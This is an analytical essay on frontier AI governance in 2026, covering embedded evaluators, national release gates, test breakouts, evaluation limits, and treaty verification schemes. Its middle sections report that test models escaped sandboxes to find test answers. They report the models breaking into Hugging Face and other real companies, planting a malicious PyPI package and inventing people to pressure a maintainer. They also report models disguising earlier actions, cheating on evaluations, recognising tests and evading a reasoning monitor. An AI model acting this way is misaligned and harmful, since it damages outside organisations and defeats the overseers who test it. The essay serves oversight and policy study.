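Some outside testers now have a kind of access they lacked before. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
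|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Can the company veto a report? | No | They publish independently |
| Redactions | Narrow ones, which Anthropic can require | Confidential information, which OpenAI can remove |
| Delays | – | OpenAI can request them |

Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

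This kind of access helps with a weakness of outside testing. An evaluator who receives a finished model for a week sees what the developer chooses to show, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Someone working inside the company can also see how its staff use the model and respond to warnings. For example, METR estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress, which nobody could have measured by putting questions to the finished model.

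The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power and independence, though. Bank examiners work for a public authority, which can demand records and order a bank to change its behaviour. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. It can publish criticism, which may embarrass the company into acting, but it can't stop a release or a training run. An evaluator who depends on continued access may also hesitate to publish the harshest version of a finding, even without pressure from the company.

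Delays to an assessor's report may matter more than redactions. If OpenAI releases a model in July and the report comes out in August, the report can't affect the release. For evaluators to support a gate, the rules would have to bar the developer from proceeding until the decision-maker has the report. The decision-maker could receive the full text in confidence, with redactions only in the public version. Companies have a fair claim to keep some details private, since a report describing an unrepaired security hole would help attackers.

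Amodei's November plan would make embedded evaluators compulsory, and he regards the September accord as a step in that direction for the whole industry. An international scheme could embed foreign evaluators alongside the American ones, but the foreign evaluators would learn how the models were built as well as how safe they were. That would probably be the first objection from governments that treat frontier models as strategic assets.

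### How national gates look from abroad

Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models in June because of an order from an American government department. Three weeks later, a foreign company that wanted to use Sol needed the American government's approval. No other government seems to have made a decision in either case, although people around the world could otherwise have bought the models.

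There was a serious argument for both restrictions. A model that helps attackers break into computers is dangerous to everyone, and checking 20 customers is much easier than checking millions. The early access that Anthropic gave to software companies also helped people abroad, because when Apple or Google repairs a hole in its software, the repair protects users in every country. But an electricity company abroad that runs its own control software gets no such help unless it has early access too.

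Under the American system, foreigners also had no guarantee of when they would get access or that they would keep it. Amodei's proposed safeguards against favouritism are meant to protect companies from the American government and would do little for a hospital in Brazil. A country that built important services on an American model would risk a later order switching them off. A cautious government might therefore prefer an open-weight model, even if it was less capable, or pay for one of its own. Either choice would reduce the number of systems that American or international release controls could cover.

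Microsoft suggests that governments agree on compatible tests and recognise each other's assessments where the methods are equivalent, much as drug regulators have begun to do. This would spare developers from repeating tests in each country and let foreign regulators see the evidence, but it would not give those regulators a say in an American decision to release or withdraw a model. Amodei wants democratic governments to control the pace of AI together. He also wants the US to seek coordination with China on safety while using export controls to keep advanced chips from China. The Chinese government would find it hard to separate the offer from the controls. American restrictions on release may delay the most dangerous American models, but the Chinese government has no reason to hold back its own developers because of tests it can't check, ordered by American officials who also decide which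 foreigners may use the results.

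## AI models that broke out of their tests in 2026

Any staged release, including the American ones, begins with a closed stage in which only testers use the model. That stage is worth having if the model stays inside the test and the test shows what the model can do and how it tends to behave. In 2026, models from four leading developers got into the computers of real organisations during tests. Models also beat one of the hardest tests the first time anyone used it.

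### Intrusions into real systems

The first case to become public began on 9 July, the day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone. Sol and an unreleased model were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment with no direct internet connection. They worked as agents, carrying out many steps without human direction. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they found an unintended route out, and their first recorded action came at 02:28 UTC. Bailey (2026) explains in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that they were looking for the answers to the test.

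The search led the models to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

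Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that by the end of the month OpenAI had found that the agents had affected more outside services than it first reported. The agents were still active on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Axios also reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. If so, OpenAI saw them before it opened Sol to the public.

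OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three intrusions, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, in records the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

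In all four cases, Claude had to break into a machine in a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access. In fact the connection was open, because Anthropic and the contractor that built the exercises, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. The instructions also failed to say which systems were off limits. The models responded in different ways:

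- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation.
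- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, having decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised that its target was real.

Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the last three intrusions on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, had similar trouble with one of the same models. It had deliberately given agents internet access during a hacking exercise, to measure what they could do under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer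 refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within an hour. They have found no resulting real-world harm.

Meta has also said that its AI hacked a real system during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Google has confirmed that one of its models entered real companies' systems.

| Tester | When it happened | Who detected it | When it became public |
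|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 9 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | 4 August |

The breakouts went unnoticed for up to seven months, but the testers disclosed them fairly quickly once somebody had noticed. The delay in noticing is more serious for a staged release, because a governing body can't base a decision on evidence that nobody has read.

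### Confusion or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic thought its cases were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because its own instructions had told the models that nothing they met was real, and test networks often contain realistic details. By September it had changed its view. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the incident and varied the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the preceding events, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but in the middle of a task it tended towards whichever interpretation let it continue.

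Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt by the agents to conceal their actions.

The finding about concealment is narrow. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In AISI's exercise, the same model edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly questioned its code. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, which later agents found and used. Some of AISI's instructions had wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, which may have pushed agents towards illegitimate ones, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

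In its July account, Anthropic took some comfort because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. It later had to qualify this because when it reran the incident, the model kept attacking most of the time.

### From three successes in ten to twelve in twelve

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into without help. Its range called The Last Ones imitates a small company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and had also solved AISI's second range in 3 of 10. These were easy targets by professional standards, because nobody defended the networks and the agent began with a foothold inside.

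AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, built with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

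| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect what members of the public could do with the models, because both ran with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might notice an intruder during those 15 hours. But the change since April is too large for these caveats to explain,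 and AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "critical" for cyber risk.

### What a result is worth

When a model succeeds at a task, the tester knows it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound. Twelve successes in twelve runs set a fairly high lower bound, because a model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time would be unlikely to succeed in all twelve. But AISI can no longer use Zero Energy to measure how much better the next model is, because a perfect score leaves no room for improvement.

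A failure is harder to interpret. AISI has found that agents appear to have different abilities when they can use more computing power, so a model that fails may only have run out of it. Sol never solved Zero Energy, and OpenAI had judged it to be below the critical level before release. Yet Sol was one of the two models that got into Hugging Face's servers. The other model, which was unreleased, may have done the difficult parts, and Hugging Face's network may have been easier to enter. Even so, Sol's failures did not prove that it couldn't break into a serious company.

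High scores can also mislead, because models cheat by finding the answer an easier way, without showing the skill that the test was meant to measure. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The Hugging Face intrusion was also an attempt to cheat, on a large scale.

METR has a different problem. It rates a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do the same work, so it keeps needing longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Timing three people on each of ten 30-hour tasks, for example, would take 900 hours of skilled work, and doubling the length of the tasks would double the hours. Automatic scoring also stops working for open-ended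 research, which has to be judged by experts, and there are few of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful.

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may work out that it is being tested. In April AISI put an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together part of its research history. A model that can do this could behave well just for the test. In the Claude incidents, by contrast, the models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse.

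Both mistakes make it hard to learn anything from a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. In the recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, however, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might be harmless in the real world, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic says it can't tell how far the results apply outside simulations. Newer models are also not necessarily safer. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

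A short calculation gives an idea of how much recognition costs. Suppose that testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that their test would expose it 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

Now suppose that a model with the tendency recognises the test half the time and behaves itself whenever it does. The test then exposes only 40% of such models, and a pass lowers the chance to

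(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 13%.

If the model always recognises the test, a pass leaves the chance at 20%. The test results would be the same in all three cases.

### Did testing fail, or did it work?

One reading of 2026 is that closed testing is itself a dangerous stage, which only licensed facilities should carry out. Testers switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, then tell it to attack something. In one respect, that makes a test more dangerous than a public release. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked all three of the intrusions it studied in depth. Virologists learned a similar lesson in 1978, when the last smallpox outbreak came from a laboratory, and the standards for keeping the virus rose steeply afterwards. In 2026 anyone a developer trusted could run these tests, and set-up errors occurred in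 Anthropic's exercises, in AISI's July exercise and in Zero Energy.

Defenders of testing answer that tests are meant to find this behaviour. In its incident report, AISI describes the deception it saw as the kind of thing it exists to uncover before more capable models are in wide use. The damage was small compared with what a criminal could do with the same models. Anthropic also believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned, and missing isolation is much easier to fix than a model's character.

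This defence fits AISI's own case well, since AISI caught the behaviour within three days, stopped it and told the public a week later. It fits the other cases badly. Anthropic's regular checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and the evidence from January went unread until August, long after the finished version of Opus 4.6 had come out. Sol was already on general release when OpenAI identified its part in the break-in. Those tests did produce the evidence, but it came too late to affect a decision on release.

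Licensing seems justified for tests that combine a very capable model, disabled safeguards and instructions to attack. It would be excessive for most other tests, and it has drawbacks even for these. A sealed facility is safer, but testers there can't see what an agent would do with real internet access, and an imitation internet gives the model another clue that it is being tested. Approving only a few facilities would also shut out independent researchers, who might find faults that those facilities miss.

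### What a testing body would need

The testing facility would have to contain a model that is trying to get out. AISI now says that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test it. It is adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic would have checked every connection beforehand and told the model which targets were off limits. An international body should also require that victims be warned, and should refuse to approve the next stage of release until someone has examined the test records.

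Anthropic's first automatic pass through its 481 million records flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At five minutes each, those would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work, so Anthropic used Claude to review them. But a monitor that Anthropic tried out, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated. A governing body would need AI reviewers from more than one developer, and people to check samples of their work. It would also have to compete for scarce staff. According to the UK government, AISI's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body, but AISI still went to an outside firm for help with Zero Energy.

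Testers also need to do much more than send a model questions. Anthropic could distinguish bias from honest confusion only because it could rerun Mythos 5 from the middle of an incident, and it also examined the model's internal activity. Outside testers would need the same access and enough time to use it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it about a week later. Wider access creates its own risks, such as theft of the weights. The British defence and security institute RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix that matches kinds of access to the risks they create. The matrix could help a governing body decide what to allow remotely and what to confine to a secure site.

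Access is also of limited use if testers can't share what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers had to take them largely on trust. That may be tolerable for a newspaper reader, but a Chinese official deciding whether to approve an American model would want the evidence.

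Even with all of this, many results will be inconclusive. METR wrote that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure. OpenAI's practice partly addresses this problem, because doubt led it to take more precautions. When early test results for an Astra model were strong but not decisive, OpenAI said it could not rule out the critical level and began preparing its safeguards and security for a model with those abilities. But the rule governed only precautions, and OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra critical and launched it anyway.

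A governing body could go further and keep a model at its present stage whenever the tests are inconclusive. To apply that rule, it would have to know how good its tests are, which it could measure by giving its testers models secretly trained to misbehave and counting how many they catch. AISI has run a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. If the testers catch only four in ten, as in the second case calculated above, a pass should count as inconclusive.

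Such a rule could become a permanent ban, because there may never be a test good enough to settle the matter. Each hold should come with a specific further test and a date for a new decision, and the model could meanwhile do work that needs no dangerous abilities. The date must be soon. AISI estimated in the summer that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra starting sometime between March and June 2027.

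## Holding outsiders to the scheme: MIRI's draft treaty and AI 2040

A staged roll-out restrains only the developers that take part in it. Suppose a governing body plans to release a new system in four six-week stages, or 168 days in all. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best models on sale. If a developer outside the scheme caught up at that speed, it would have an equally capable system nine days into the third stage. For the remaining 75 days, people whom the governing body hadn't yet admitted could use the outsider's system instead, and the developer that had agreed to wait would be losing customers. If the outsider's weights were public, nobody could withdraw the system.

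Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that gap at six to seven months in October. With a gap of that size, the same roll-out would finish two to six weeks before an outsider caught up. But the gap may be closing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

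All these figures are rough because they depend on when the gap is measured and which test is used. Raschka counts the days between the first sale of a commercial model with a given score and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap had grown by another 29 days by December because no better open-weight model had appeared. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten where they are private, as one would expect if some developers had trained their models on the published questions. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months on its general index since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

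A governing body would need to know how long rivals would take to match the leading system if it had never gone on sale, and no benchmark measures this. The delay could be longer than these figures suggest, because developers finish a model some time before they release it and rivals can't train on the answers of a system they can't use. It could also be shorter, because the nearest rival may be a company that keeps its weights private.

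Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restricting a model like Claude Mythos Preview no longer had much point. That seems too strong, because defenders can repair a lot of software in four months. But a repair also shows attackers the vulnerability it fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

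A governing body would have to cut each stage to about three weeks to fit four into 93 days, which would leave even less time for slow harms to appear. The alternative is to slow the outsiders down. MIRI's draft treaty and AI 2040 both try to do this on a scale that would change the whole AI industry.

### A treaty that would stop the clock

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that thinks developers are not on track to align superintelligence before they build it. In 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US stopped alone, and that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped. They therefore want the US and China to lead a coalition that restrains everyone, potentially for decades.

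The treaty would limit training by the number of operations it uses. Developers could train with fewer than 10^22 operations without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to show their code and data to the coalition's technical staff, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Larger runs would be illegal. The 10^24 ceiling is a thousandth of the one in MacAskill's draft for Intelsat for AGI, and about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

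Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The number follows from the limits on training. An H100 can realistically do about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 do about 1.6 × 10^16. They would take

10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or a week, to reach the level at which inspectors step in, and two years to reach the ceiling. Larger clusters are much faster, and the coalition would look for them first.

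| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering it | Usefulness of satellites in finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadline falls at about the time an illegal run started on the first day could finish. These dates come from an appendix on how to phase in registration. The treaty's text gives countries 120 days to find every cluster, which looks unrealistic for the smallest. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

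### Why the treaty also limits research

MIRI's limit on compute, like MAGIC's, would gradually stop working as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If outsiders know the same methods as the leader but can use only 1/*k* of the compute that the leader used, they will match its model after

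*t* = ln *k* / ln 3

years. With a tenth of the compute they need 2.1 years, and with a thousandth they need 6.3. One good idea can shorten this a great deal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which was worth 1.8 years of ordinary progress. Even without such a leap, a single chip would be able to do after two and a half years what takes 16 at the start.

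The treaty would therefore ban research on better general training methods, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, follow the careers of people who used to work in the banned fields, and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and a few people testing an idea on ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

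The plan also has stages, mostly diplomatic ones. The US and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs, and later negotiate limits and try out inspections. The treaty would take effect only after these steps. Researchers would use the halt to work on alignment, and the world would eventually build superintelligence. One possible condition for lifting the ban is a globally monitored development project, so MIRI's plan could end in a managed roll-out.

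The draft treaty is already dated. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models couldn't do much to advance AI research, so the treaty restricts training and mostly leaves people free to run the models they have. By November 2026 METR had found that Anthropic's models were nearly doubling the company's rate of progress. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could advance research this way, the controls would have to cover their use as well as their training, which would make the controls more invasive.

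### A slower race in public

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, uses a scenario to recommend slowing AI rather than halting it for decades. In the scenario, the US and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, and calls the plan the least bad one it knows of.

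In the plan summarised in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), capabilities grow quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, the participating countries pause when models are about as able as human geniuses, so that researchers can work on alignment. They then deploy millions of these systems. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, adds that permits would limit growth in compute and robots. Models released to the public would be deliberately made poor at AI research, which is the closest the plan comes to staged access.

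The most unusual part is that all AI research becomes public. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that, roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, and run any experiment a researcher can. Governments could then notice dangerous work in another country and bargain over whether to ban it. Dozens of companies would also catch up with the leaders, so nobody inside the scheme would have to fear that a rival was secretly far ahead.

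Publishing everything would also give each discovery to anyone running a secret project. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo answers that a secret project would have too few chips to keep up, because about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

The value of hidden chips depends heavily on what everyone else is doing. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors miss 1.5% of them, the share that Plan A would leave untracked. Those 300,000 chips could perform 10^27 operations in 39 days. Under Plan A, their owner would compete with legal projects that had far more compute and kept improving. Under MIRI's treaty, the same owner could train a model with a thousand times the legal maximum of compute while no one else advanced. A strict halt therefore needs much better inspection than a plan that lets development continue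 slowly.

### How to check what a chip is doing

Both plans depend on verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to check, because nobody can build a frontier model without it. The most advanced chips also come from very few companies. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

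An inspectorate would have to find the chips, make sure they stay where they are, and work out what they are used for. Countries can do some of this without permission, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. To find smaller ones, governments would need sales records, laws that require owners to report their chips, and interviews with the technicians who install them.

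According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors with access to data centres could immediately start counting the chips there and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. Chips whose location could be verified remotely would make these visits unnecessary, but a government might tamper with them.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A crude method is to connect them with slow cables. With the training methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow cables would allow normal use but prevent large training runs. A more precise method is recomputation. Devices on the network record what goes in and out of a group of chips, and the operator declares what work the chips did. Inspectors then repeat a random sample of this work on chips they trust, and if the results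 don't match the record, the declaration was false.

Inspectors need about 300 random samples to be 95% sure of catching an operator who has lied about 1% of the work, according to the rule of three used in drug trials. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, enough to break MIRI's limit in 12 days. The calculation assumes that the devices record all the traffic, so it would not hold if the operator sent some through a hidden cable.

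| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Where the large data centres are | Available now |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether any leave | Could start once countries grant access |
| Slow connections | That chips can't train a large model together | Possible, but depends on current training methods |
| Recomputation | Whether declared work is genuine | Pilot stage |
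| Monitoring built into chips | Location and use, from a distance | Two to five years for a secure version, on a 2025 estimate |

*AI Verification is needed*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's recomputation pilot, which covers a single rack of chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* says the technology will take one to two years to develop, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests a few years of serious effort. In 2026 the think tank IFP was still asking for places to test the hardware and for a first fully verifiable data centre. Both forecasts could easily be too optimistic, since nobody has yet tried to run such a system against a determined state.

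David (in Somerville) (2026), who admits to not being an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, and that better tools would let the data centres switch back on. MIRI's draft treaty likewise requires chips to stay off if nobody can verify what they are doing. This rule makes early verification feasible, but very expensive for countries whose hospitals and companies rely on the chips.

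### What inspectors would still miss

A country can show inspectors every site it has declared but can't prove that there are no others. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one place could pass the treaty's ceiling in three hours. A building that held them all would be hard to hide, but smaller groups of chips in many buildings would not be, especially if researchers find better ways to train across separate sites.

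Inspectors also can't detect a new idea for a training method, which could make small, legal clusters dangerous, perhaps with little warning. MIRI's draft treaty tries to prevent such a discovery by banning the research, whereas Plan A relies on public research to reveal it quickly. A ban loses useful science and may drive some of the work underground, where nobody can check it for safety. Publication warns people about the method but also teaches them how to use it, and governments can't ban what people have already learned.

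Compute checks are weakest against stolen or published weights, because anyone who has the weights can skip training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, MIRI's limit for an unregistered cluster, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so they could run it. The model would be slow with many users, but it might be fast enough for one group of hackers. The developer's own security would have to prevent theft.

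### Trade, sanctions and force

Cutting a country off from advanced chips is the least violent way to slow it down. Under MIRI's treaty, states outside the coalition couldn't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member countries. This would probably work against most states, because they couldn't build their own TSMC. But China already makes some AI chips, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out despite years of American export controls, so the threat is much stronger if China helps enforce it. Members would keep their access to chips, much as states in good standing would keep their benefits in MacAskill's proposal. In the step-by-step exchange model, this access is a lasting benefit that a cheat would lose.

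If a member suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The coalition's Executive Council could then order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the violator's project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and it couldn't annex territory. Other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as an act of aggression.

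A country that wants to leave the treaty must give a year's notice and, during that year, give up all its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It remains open to attack afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate with these terms. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted the sanctions and continued its weapons programme.

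Their precedents for force are the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of these targets had nuclear weapons, so the cases are weak evidence of whether the US would bomb a data centre in China, or what China would do next. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, and a member under attack might well break it. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model isn't an armed attack. Bombing the chips also wouldn't destroy copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere.

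Mistakes are a serious danger too. Suppose that there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has a secret project. Suppose also that an intelligence agency would detect such a project 80% of the time but would raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong seven times in ten. Inspections are meant to prevent such mistakes by letting someone investigate before any government attacks, but the treaty has a weakness in this part.

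### Who would be the judge?

The Executive Council starts with two members, the US and China, and acts only by consensus. Every challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, needs the Council's approval. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or veto a finding that it had broken the treaty. MIRI's draft gives the two countries most able to build superintelligence the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946.

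Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement reflects who has power. Neither the US nor China would be likely to join a treaty that let others rule that it had broken the terms. To compensate, each would run its own verification, receive all the coalition's data, and keep the right to act alone. In practice, each government would then judge whether the other had complied. This may be realistic, but it leaves the decision to the party most likely to suspect the worst. Smaller countries would have even less reason to trust the arrangement, because the Council could amend the treaty for everyone without their consent.

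Plan A has no judge to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project, objects that the plan describes in detail how two countries could destroy each other's compute, but hardly at all how they would settle a disagreement before doing so. When a Chinese company in the scenario finds a way for models to learn on the job, American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees. The critic thinks governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and doubts that any voting rule would suit both sides.

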